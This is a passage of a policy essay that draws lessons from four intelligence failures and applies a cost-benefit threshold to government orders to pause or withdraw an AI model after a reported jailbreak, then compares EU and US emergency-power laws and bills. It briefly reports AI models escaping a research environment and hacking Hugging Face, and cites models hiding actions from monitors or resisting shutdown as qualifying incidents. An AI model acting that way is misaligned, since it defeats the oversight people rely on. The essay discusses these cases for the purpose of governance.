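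Some officials doubted the attack but kept quiet. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, later recalled that they knew the Navy's reports were poor but had orders to give only the facts, without commenting on the quality of the evidence. Cline said Johnson disliked uncertainty. Johnson was also running for election against Barry Goldwater, who would have gained if Johnson had seemed weak. These were reasons to act quickly, but waiting a day would not have put the destroyers in greater danger, because they had already left the area and could defend themselves. American aircraft struck on 5 August. The North Vietnamese shot down two, killing one pilot and capturing the other. Two days later Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which became Johnson's legal authority for expanding the war.

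The remaining dispute is about how honestly the NSA handled the intercepts. Hanyok found that staff left almost 90 percent of the relevant material out of their summaries and later chronology, and skewed the rest to support the claim of an attack. He found no conspiracy to manufacture evidence. In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, accepts that there was no attack but denies that anyone skewed the intelligence. He points out that the NSA sent its individual reports to the CIA and the Joint Chiefs, and that Johnson knew about the doubt over "comrades". Both men could be right about what was sent, since a busy official may read only the summary and not the reports behind it.

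Giles also defends the marines' first warning, arguing that most commanders would rather have a warning that proves wrong than none. That seems right for a warning, which does little harm if the crews merely take precautions. The argument is a much weaker defence of using the same intercept to justify an air strike.

### Yom Kippur, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on Saturday 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The war killed over 2,000 Israelis and wounded over 7,000, according to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. Israel had received many warnings in the days before the attack. But its director of military intelligence, Major-General Eli Zeira, did not conclude that war was coming until about 4:30 that morning, and he expected it to start at 6 p.m. The reserves, on whom Israel's defence depended,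 had less than ten hours to mobilise.

The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), traced the error to what Israelis came to call "the conception". This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. It allowed intelligence officers to explain away almost anything they saw. The forces massing along the Suez Canal were larger than ever before, but the officers attributed this to an exercise like those Egypt had held in other years. They judged Syria's deployment to be defensive. Their confidence began to weaken on Friday 5 October, but their summary still put the probability of war at "low" or even "lower than low".

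Zeira had also promised the army that he would always give enough warning for an orderly call-up. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, but the generals had relied on it so completely that they had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. Without such a plan, an error in the assessment was far more dangerous.

Israel had ways to test the conception before it failed. Ginsburg reports in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* that the army's chief intelligence analyst asked several times a day that week to switch on sophisticated listening devices in Egypt, and that Zeira, the head of military intelligence, kept refusing. The commission also faulted Zeira for not using measures that might have revealed important information. If he was confident that Egypt was only exercising, he had little reason to look for proof, but he needed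 to check whether that confidence was justified.

The political leaders heard only one assessment because only military intelligence evaluated reports for the government. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, collected them. According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, Prime Minister Golda Meir had worried about an attack for months, but Zeira and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan had reassured her. At a meeting on 3 October, an intelligence officer said that war did not seem likely, and nobody disagreed, according to the commission's chronology in *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?*. Meir put the subject on the agenda for the next regular Cabinet meeting, on Sunday 7 October, which was the day after the war began.

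A second opinion might not have helped much, however. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* acknowledges that the agency's analysts also expected no attack. They thought Arab military weakness would deter one, and did not explore whether leaders might risk defeat for political ends. Two agencies can agree and both be wrong if they share an assumption. Israel later gave an office the permanent job of arguing against the prevailing assessment.

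The usual explanation for Israel's complacency is a false alarm earlier in the year. In April and May 1973, reports suggested that Egypt was about to attack. Israel called up some reserves at considerable expense, but no war came, and Zeira, who had thought war unlikely, seemed to have been right. On this account, that expense made everyone reluctant to mobilise again in October.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes much of this story, using records of the meetings held at the time. It argues that Israel's leaders never regarded war as imminent that spring, and that the army called up the reserves for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, the episode is poor evidence that false alarms make officials ignore later warnings. More seriously, the article finds that intelligence officers went back to relying on the conception in the autumn, after the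 event they had clearly said would make it out of date. The conception's condition for war was met in April, when Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft reached Egypt, and the government accordingly told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer.

The commission blamed Zeira and his head of research, Arye Shalev, and recommended removing both. It also held the chief of staff, David Elazar, personally responsible. On 5 October Elazar had put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front despite Zeira's assessment. Shmuel Even, in INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, credits this as deliberate risk management. The commission thought Elazar should have gone further and recommended a partial mobilisation at the beginning of the week and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if Egypt's and Syria's intentions were still unclear. In its view, the size and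 position of their forces justified a costly precaution before anybody could prove that they meant to attack.

The commission did not find Dayan or Meir at fault, and it praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on Saturday morning. Elazar resigned, complaining that it had judged him and Dayan by different criteria. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, notes that Israelis still debate whether intelligence officers or politicians were to blame. Oren's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* traces the idea of the conception to the commission and rightly points out that planners cannot do without working assumptions. Zeira's assumption was reasonable when Israeli officers first adopted it, but he was wrong to keep it after the evidence had changed.

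### Al-Shifa, August 1998

On 7 August 1998, bombers attacked the US embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, killing one employee and wounding eleven, according to Encyclopedia.pub. President Bill Clinton said the factory was "associated with the bin Laden network" and involved in producing materials for chemical weapons, but its owner, Salah Idris, denied both claims (Karon, 2000, *U.S. faces court action over Sudan bombing*).

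The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an American agent had secretly collected near the plant. US officials said that it contained EMPTA, a chemical from which weapons makers can produce the nerve agent VX. They also cited intercepted communications. To get from the soil to a justified strike, officials had to assume that:

- the laboratory had identified the chemical correctly;
- the chemical came from the factory and not from somewhere nearby;
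- somebody had made or stored it there to produce VX;
- the work was still going on when the missiles were launched;
- the factory or its owner had real ties to Osama bin Laden.

A chain like this is less likely to be right than any single step in it. If each of the five steps were a hypothetical 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole chain would be only about 33 percent likely (0.8 to the fifth power). An official can therefore be fairly confident about every step and still probably be wrong about the conclusion.

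Several of the steps were open to challenge. CBS News' *Sudan Plant* reported the official claim that EMPTA's only known use was in nerve gas. According to a New York Times report summarised by the World Socialist Web Site (1998), the international body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty contradicted within days the claim that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use. Human Rights Watch (1998) objected that the sample showed only that the chemical had been present months before the attack. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) reported that the investigations firm Kroll Associates found no evidence of secret activity at the plant and only ordinary security. Kroll's findings were part of the case being assembled for Idris, the plant's owner, so they need independent support too.

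Officials had more time to resolve these doubts than the thirteen days between the embassy bombings and the strike. According to the official account reported in *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), the sample was collected two months before the strike and analysed a month later. The result was therefore about a month old by the time of the strike, which left time to try for a second sample. The bombings made the question urgent without strengthening the soil evidence.

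Press reports the following year described doubts inside the government as well. Analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the case tying the plant to bin Laden or to chemical weapons was weak. Officials later acknowledged that the evidence was less solid than they had first suggested, but they have continued to defend the strike. The New York Review of Books sets out their reasoning. The CIA had concluded that only VX production could explain the quantity of the chemical in the sample and had ruled out even an accident, and other intelligence showed that bin Laden's network was planning further attacks. If both judgements were right, sparing the factory might have let terrorists obtain a nerve agent.

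That argument deserves weight, because a missed threat of this kind could have killed thousands of people. But it depends on a chemical analysis that outsiders have never been able to check. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States rejected calls for a UN investigation and refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the sample. The New York Review of Books also raises the possibility that the missiles hit the wrong site, because a former associate of bin Laden gave testimony pointing to a compound a few miles away. On the public evidence, the strike was probably a response to a false alarm, though this is less certain than in the Gulf of Tonkin case.

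### Iraq, 2002

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on a possible war, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Such an estimate is supposed to be the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement. The agencies wrote this one in about three weeks and stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program". After the invasion in March 2003, searchers found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme.

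The Senate Intelligence Committee spent a year examining the estimate. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people, and its nine Republicans and eight Democrats unanimously approved the 511-page report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) quotes the report's central finding, that the main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". In 2005, a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman told President George W. Bush that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported.

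The judgement about biological weapons depended mainly on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile weapons laboratories to German intelligence. The US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed his reports without trying to validate them, and he turned out to have invented his story. Warning signs had appeared before the estimate was finished, but analysts discounted them. The Robb–Silberman Commission concluded that analysts had tended to believe information that fitted their theories.

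A warning about the source Curveball may have reached the director of the CIA without being passed on. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* describes a telephone call in which an officer said he had warned the director, George Tenet, not to rely on Curveball. The officer said Tenet answered with something like "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet told the commission he did not recall the warning. Another senior official, James Pavitt, knew of problems in handling Curveball but did not know that the biological assessment relied mainly on him. Officials who hear that a source is doubtful may do nothing if they don't know how much depends on it.

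The agencies' judgment about nuclear weapons relied chiefly on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. OnTheIssues (2005) reproduces the commission's finding that most agencies wrongly thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets. Energy Department specialists, who knew the most about centrifuges, had thought the tubes poorly suited to that use, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The estimate recorded their dissent, but the majority view prevailed. Counting agencies was a bad way to settle a technical question that a few specialists understood much better than everyone else.

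The Senate committee also criticised analysts for building new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. For example, analysts might conclude one year that a country probably has a weapons programme. The next year, analysts might take the programme as given and conclude that it is probably growing. Readers would then see only one "probably", although the conclusion rests on two uncertain judgements. Officials would have made the same mistake in June 2026 if they inferred the danger of the Fable jailbreak from Mythos's reputation alone.

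The assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons had some basis. Britain's Butler Review (2004) recognised that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had persistently tried to deceive UN inspectors. But this history also let analysts treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. An inspection cannot test an assumption if finding weapons and failing to find them would both count as support for it.

The Butler Review, led by a former head of the British civil service, found similar faults in London. It criticised "over-reliance" on human sources whom the Secret Intelligence Service had not properly validated, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). The government had published a dossier in September 2002 to make its case. The review found that the dossier left out the intelligence committee's warnings about the limits of the evidence and may have suggested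 "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case" (RFE/RL, 2004). Prime Minister Tony Blair may have strengthened that impression by calling the dossier "extensive, detailed and authoritative" (PBS, 2004). The review also said that the dossier's claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes should not have appeared in that form.

It is harder to establish how far politics shaped the assessments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift from earlier American assessments to the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that analysts had come under undue influence. The Robb–Silberman Commission found no indication that the agencies had distorted the evidence. How politicians used the intelligence is a separate question. When the Senate committee finished its later reports, Senator Jay Rockefeller said that the administration had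 repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even non-existent (FAS, *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*).

The three-week deadline explains only part of the failure. In the more than five months between the estimate and the invasion, doubts about Curveball grew, and UN inspectors returned to Iraq and did not find the weapons. The agencies could have revised the estimate's main judgements in light of this evidence before the war, but they did not.

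### Which faults recurred

The table marks five faults in each case. "Partly" means the fault occurred in a limited form or the evidence for it is disputed.

| Fault | Tonkin, 1964 | Yom Kippur, 1973 | Al-Shifa, 1998 | Iraq, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single source | Partly: one translation supplied two of the five grounds | Partly: many reports, but only one body assessed them | Partly: one soil sample, supported by intercepts | Yes: Curveball, on biological weapons |
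| Untested assumption | Yes: the intercepted message concerned the destroyers | Yes: Egypt would wait for more air power | Yes: the chemical could only mean VX | Yes: Iraq had kept its weapons and was hiding them |
| Caveats lost on the way up | Partly: Hanyok and the NSA disagree | No: the assessors were themselves too sure | Partly: officials overstated the evidence in public | Yes: most clearly in the British dossier |
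| Dissent not heard | Yes: doubters kept quiet | Partly: Zeira refused requests to collect more evidence | Partly: press reports describe doubts at the State Department | Partly: the estimate recorded the dissent on the tubes, but the warning about Curveball had no effect |
| No date for re-examination | Yes: the strike went ahead without the search for wreckage that Herrick had suggested | Partly: the Cabinet discussion was set for a day too late | Yes: no second sample is known | Yes: no revision in over five months |

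An untested assumption is the only factor that appears in full in all four cases. That makes it a plausible cause of failure, but the comparison has a serious weakness because it includes no successes. These cases are famous because they went badly, and governments don't set up commissions to study sound decisions. If analysts left an important assumption untested in every failure but also in 95 of every 100 successes, untested assumptions would be only about 1.05 times as common among failures as among successes, so finding one would hardly help to predict failure.

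Some successes involved similar habits. The raid that killed bin Laden in 2011 went ahead on circumstantial evidence. Zeira's low estimate of the chance of war was right in May 1973, and an inquiry that summer might well have praised him for keeping calm. Investigators who know the outcome can also pick out the one warning that mattered more easily than officials who had to find it among many irrelevant ones at the time.

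Cases in which the same alarm led to a different decision are more useful but rare. The Gulf of Tonkin provides one. On 18 September 1964, two other American destroyers on the same kind of patrol picked up radar contacts, fired almost 300 rounds at them and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. This time, Hanyok reports, the Joint Chiefs ordered a search of the area for the next morning while planners prepared another retaliatory strike. The searchers found no debris or oil slick, and Johnson did not order the strike.

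The comparison suggests that a day's delay and a simple physical check can prevent a false alarm from becoming an attack. The comparison is imperfect because by September Johnson already had his resolution from Congress and so had less to gain from retaliating. But Herrick had asked for much the same search in August, and it would have been just as easy then.

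## Deciding how strong the evidence must be for each measure

How much evidence an official should demand depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm and how much from failing to act on a real threat. A few rough numbers are enough to work this out. Waiting a day before retaliating for the reported Gulf of Tonkin attack in August 1964 would have done President Johnson very little harm. A day's delay could do far more harm if criminals were using a jailbroken model to break into hospitals.

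### The break-even rule

Suppose a measure costs C whether or not the threat is real, and averts harm worth A if it is. If the likelihood that the threat is real is p, the measure averts p × A on average. It is worth taking when that is more than C, so the official should act when

p > C / A

Suppose a jailbroken model could cause $10 billion of damage. A three-day pause would cost the developer and its users $100 million and would halve the damage, averting $5 billion. The pause is worth ordering if the likelihood of the damage occurring without it is above 2 percent ($100 million divided by $5 billion). An 18-day halt at the same daily cost would total $600 million, so if it averted the same $5 billion, the likelihood would have to be above 12 percent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for Fable.

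The 12 percent threshold applies only to the choice between the long halt and doing nothing. If a three-day pause would avert as much harm, it is better than the long halt no matter how likely the threat is.

Both thresholds are far below 50 percent. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which makes sense when wrongly ruling for either side would be about equally bad. In this example, failing to pause for a real threat does about fifty times as much harm as pausing for a false one. An official who waits until a threat is more likely real than not will fail to act on many threats that justified a pause.

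But an official who follows the rule will usually be wrong. Imagine 100 separate alarms, each with a 3 percent chance of being real. Pausing the model every time costs $10 billion and averts about $15 billion of harm, so the pauses are worthwhile. About 97 of the 100 alarms would still be false, and legislators who reviewed the pauses one by one would probably conclude that the official was incompetent.

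### What moves the threshold

The table changes one assumption at a time in the three-day pause.

| Change | Cost of the pause | Harm averted | Break-even likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $5 billion | 2% |
| There is a 40 percent chance that the pause lasts 18 days | $300 million | $5 billion | 6% |
| Half of the avertable harm happens before the order takes effect | $100 million | $2.5 billion | 4% |
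| Defenders lose the model, which allows $150 million of extra damage | $250 million | $5 billion | 5% |
| A false alarm costs the government $200 million in lost credibility | $100 million, plus $200 million if the threat is absent | $5 billion | 5.8% |

A pause does little harm only if officials can and will end it. In June, Commerce took 18 days to lift its controls, partly because the two sides had to negotiate new safeguards first. An official who plans a three-day pause should therefore allow for the chance that it will last much longer. Officials should also consider whether the threatened harm can be reversed. A leaked recipe for a pathogen cannot be recalled, so there is a strong reason to act before the leak. Officials have little reason to act immediately if waiting a day would not make the damage harder to undo.

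Delay reduces what a measure can achieve. In the extreme case, thieves already have a copy of the weights, so halting the company's own service would prevent almost no harm. Even certainty that the theft occurred would not justify the halt.

Some of the model's users defend computer systems, and attackers benefit when those users lose access to it. This was Moussouris's main objection to the June order. It means that a complete halt requires stronger evidence, but it is also a reason to exempt vetted defenders, as the government did for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

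Lost credibility enters the rule a little differently because acting damages the government's credibility only when the threat is absent. If that loss is F, the rule becomes p > (C + F) / (A + F), which gives the 5.8 percent in the table. F is very hard to estimate. The usual example of a false alarm that made officials ignore the next warning is Israel's in the spring of 1973, but the evidence that it had this effect is poor. There are some signs of diplomatic harm, however. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes foreign governments as increasingly wary of Washington's control over American models, and cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". Missing a real threat also damages a government's credibility, and that loss counts in favor of acting.

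### When to wait six hours for a test

Suppose the official thinks the threat is 10 percent likely, and testers can settle the question in six hours. The threshold for the three-day pause is 2 percent, so the official would order the pause if no test were available. Waiting for the result saves an average of $90 million in pause costs, because there is a 90 percent chance that the test will show the pause to be unnecessary.

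Waiting also has a cost. If the $5 billion of avertable harm would build up evenly over the three days, about $417 million of it would occur in the first six hours. The threat has a 10 percent chance of being real, so the average loss from waiting is about $42 million. The official should still wait, because waiting comes out about $48 million ahead.

In general, if D is the harm that a real threat would do during the test, waiting is better when

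(1 − p) × C > p × D

At a likelihood of 30 percent, waiting would save $70 million and lose $125 million, so the official should act at once. The savings and losses are equal at a likelihood of about 19 percent. The speed of the harm matters just as much. If all the harm would happen within twelve hours, half of it would be done before the test finished, and waiting would be a mistake even at a likelihood of 10 percent.

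If the test is less reliable and misses one real threat in ten, the official will sometimes leave a dangerous model running after a reassuring result. In this example, that mistake costs about $45 million on average, which cancels nearly all of the gain from waiting.

The official can often do better by pausing the model only while the test runs. A six-hour pause would cost about $8 million at the same daily rate and prevent an average of $42 million in harm. The real cost would be somewhat higher because the first minutes of a shutdown do more damage than later ones, as customers' jobs fail halfway through and some customers start looking for another supplier. Even so, a six-hour pause is a much smaller step than the open-ended withdrawal the White House demanded on 12 June.

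### Where the rule breaks down

The rule requires an estimate of how likely the danger is, and in the first hours nobody may have a good one. An official might only be able to say that the likelihood is between 1 and 20 percent. That is enough to decide on measures that cause little disruption. If blocking one prompt technique is worthwhile above 0.25 percent, the official can order it because the whole range is above that threshold. But the range includes both 2 percent and 12 percent, so it is too wide to decide whether to halt the model. The official has to narrow it first or admit that the decision is partly a guess.

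Extreme losses cause a different problem, because they can justify a measure at probabilities too small to test. If the possible loss is $10 trillion and a pause would avert half of it, a $100 million pause is justified when the probability of the loss is above 0.002 percent, or one in 50,000. No tester can tell a danger of one in 50,000 from one of one in five million, so anyone who could describe a large enough catastrophe would be able to get any model shut down. Philosophers call this kind of argument, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else, Pascal's mugging.

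Another objection is that the rule relies on averages. Averages are a good guide for an official who will face many similar decisions, because the good and bad results even out over time. They do not even out if one of the bad results is the destruction of the country or human extinction. Someone who takes that possibility seriously may reasonably accept greater sacrifices to avoid it than the rule allows.

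Neither objection has an agreed answer. A sensible compromise is to require some diagnostic evidence about the particular model before acting, however terrible the imagined outcome, and then start with measures that are easy to undo.

### A ladder of measures

Officials usually have options between doing nothing and ordering a total halt. The table lists five measures in order of cost, with illustrative figures for the same $10 billion threat. The last column gives the likelihood above which each measure is better than the one before it.

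| Measure | Evidence it should need | Cost | Harm averted | Better than the previous measure above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the company for logs, prompts and access for testing | A specific report that somebody could check | Very small | None directly | Not applicable |
| Block the reported technique, or the accounts using it | One successful reproduction, or logs that show misuse | $5 million | $2 billion | 0.25% |
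| Limit the model to vetted users for three days | Reproduction by people independent of the original source, and some sign of a capability gain | $40 million | $4 billion | 1.75% |
| Pause the model for everyone for three days | Also a plausible route to serious harm, and a reason to think narrower measures would fail | $100 million | $5 billion | 6% |
| Withdraw the model for 18 days | Also a comparison with older and rival models, a check of other explanations, and the company's reply | $600 million | $8 billion | 17% |

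Each measure should also be compared with the previous one, because a measure can pass its own test and still be the worse choice. At a likelihood of 5 percent, a three-day pause easily passes its own 2 percent test. But limiting the model to vetted users would avert most of the same harm for $60 million less, so it is the better choice until the likelihood reaches 6 percent. The table's estimate for the 18-day withdrawal is generous because it assumes that the extra time lets the company build a proper fix, which averts $8 billion in harm instead of $5 billion.

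The evidence column is separate from the likelihood because an unchecked estimate can be badly wrong. An anonymous post might lead an official to think a threat is 20 percent likely, and an hour of testing might cut that to 1 percent. If harm is minutes away, the official may have to act on the rough estimate and collect the missing evidence while the order is in force. The official has much less excuse if that evidence is still missing in the second week.

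The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, describes other intermediate steps. It would have the government consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move essential operations to an earlier version. The last option could be especially useful where a hospital or power company depends on the model.

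In June 2026 the government started near the top of the ladder and worked down. By the afternoon of 12 June, officials had Amazon's findings and reportedly the NSA's check of them. This evidence was enough to justify asking Anthropic to block the technique, although the company couldn't build a new classifier in an afternoon. If officials also thought there was, say, a 10 percent chance that the jailbreak unlocked Mythos-level hacking, a short pause would have been defensible on the illustrative figures. Keeping Fable offline for another two weeks is harder to defend, because testers could have compared it with other models in a few days. The comparison that Anthropic eventually published suggested very little capability gain.

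### What the laws and bills require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) already gives the European Commission powers to stop dangerous models. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission when the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

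Congress has only bills and drafts. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the most detailed July text, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which LegiScan lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*). Anthropic circulated a rival draft privately until Politico published it on 16 October (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

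| Text | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | Review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 90 to 93 | For mitigation, "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation; for withdrawal, "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No fixed level, but the Commission must give reasons | EU courts | Law; the 2024 text starts these powers in August 2026 |
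| FRONTIER Act, July text | "Imminent catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" | Hearing inside the department; court review after a final order | July version in committee; Trahan has revised it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | None stated | Petition to the Secretary, and review by a federal appeals court | Proposed in July; not law |
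| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Commerce must prove its case without deference from the court | Court rules before any order takes effect | Leaked; Anthropic has promised changes |
| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" | Secretary of Commerce | No standard in the sponsors' announcement | Sponsors promise "due process" | Discussion draft |

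None of the triggers in the table comes with a number, so officials would have to decide what likelihood is enough. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" and an imminent one as "present or impending", but it does not define "material" or "adequate evidence". A Secretary could read the test as requiring a 2 percent likelihood or a 60 percent one. The bill comes close to the break-even rule for a company's routine safety work, where independent auditors must assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. It does not apply that comparison to emergency orders.

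The FRONTIER Act also counts only harm from a single incident. A jailbreak that helped criminals carry out 200 separate attacks, each causing $10 million in damage, would do $2 billion of damage in total, but the Secretary could not use this power to stop the jailbreak. An order can be limited to certain users or uses, but even the narrowest order must meet the same threshold of catastrophic harm. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly criticizes the bill for requiring companies to report harmless losses of control while letting the government act only on very large risks. Requiring less evidence for a report than for an order is sensible, but the bill leaves a gap when an official wants to block one technique because of a moderate danger.

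Capability gain would be a difficult issue under this bill, as it was in June, because the text supports two readings. The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with cyber weapons that is "not publicly available". Anthropic could argue that Fable's help was publicly available because GPT-5.5 offered the same. But the bill's separate exemption for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. The government could reply that the sponsors did not want help from one model to count as publicly available just because another model offers it.

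The bill lets the Secretary issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a "preliminary determination", before making a formal finding. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. At the daily cost in the earlier example, a 45-day order would cost $1.5 billion, which is justified if the chance that it averts a $5 billion loss is above 30 percent. For a three-day order, the threshold is only 2 percent, yet the bill sets the same test for both.

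The requirement for technical evidence also has a weakness. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the department has already published methods for making one. A Secretary who never published any methods would never have to prepare an assessment.

Section 8 is meant to replace improvised measures such as Secretary Lutnick's is-informed letter in June. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls it the exclusive means of restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter cited military-intelligence use. A future Secretary who gave the same reason could argue that section 8 did not apply, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

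Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision keeps a power to block dangerous models but no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, can be used only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has already happened. The threshold for harm is lower than in the FRONTIER Act, at 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. An incident can also qualify without any damage, for instance if a model conceals its actions from a monitoring system or interferes with an instruction to shut it down. But a warning that a jailbreak might soon help attackers would not be enough, so the Secretary could not have used this power on 12 June unless officials had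 evidence of an actual incident.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu justified the bill partly by pointing to two OpenAI models that had just escaped a research environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A company in that position could claim that the break-in was part of a test. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a model that has reached another company's computers is no longer in one. It would be better for the bill to settle this explicitly before an emergency.

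The EU's law has the opposite problem with its most drastic measure, withdrawing a model. The Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but Article 93 doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawal. The general EU principle that measures must be proportionate probably fills the gap. The procedure is also slow by the standards of June 2026, because a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, except in urgent cases.

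According to Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills, the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most of its other provisions would start after 18 months. Those provisions include placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could gather the evidence an emergency decision needs. Until then, the Secretary could order a halt but would lack much of that evidence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, also covered in the comparison, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Such a licensing system makes the developer show that a model is safe enough, whereas an emergency order normally requires the government to show that it is dangerous. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that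 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June, covers the inspection of AI models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as expanding voluntary oversight without formal licensing or required clearance. Agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model above the threshold before trusted partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the work. Israel had a similar weakness in 1973, when military intelligence alone assessed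 the warnings. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had still not published its framework in mid-October. Without the framework, outsiders cannot judge how much evidence the government requires.

### The dispute over acting before proof

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

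Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a very high standard of proof can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that governments start with rules that produce evidence, and they set out 15 such regulatory goals.

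*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) puts more emphasis on grounding policy in scientific understanding rather than hype, but it also calls for policy that speeds up the production of evidence, for example through testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers. The two papers therefore agree about many of the less drastic measures. A government can demand logs and access for testing before it has proof of danger, because these measures impose little burden and are meant to find out whether the danger is real. Neither paper gives much support for a complete halt based on one company's report.

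The tobacco comparison is a good reason to be suspicious when a company says the evidence against its product is insufficient, but it doesn't show that the company is wrong. Anthropic had a financial motive for calling the Fable jailbreak minor, yet the later tests largely supported that assessment. Governments have motives too, and a low standard of proof would make it easier for officials to punish a company they disliked. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon when its models went offline.

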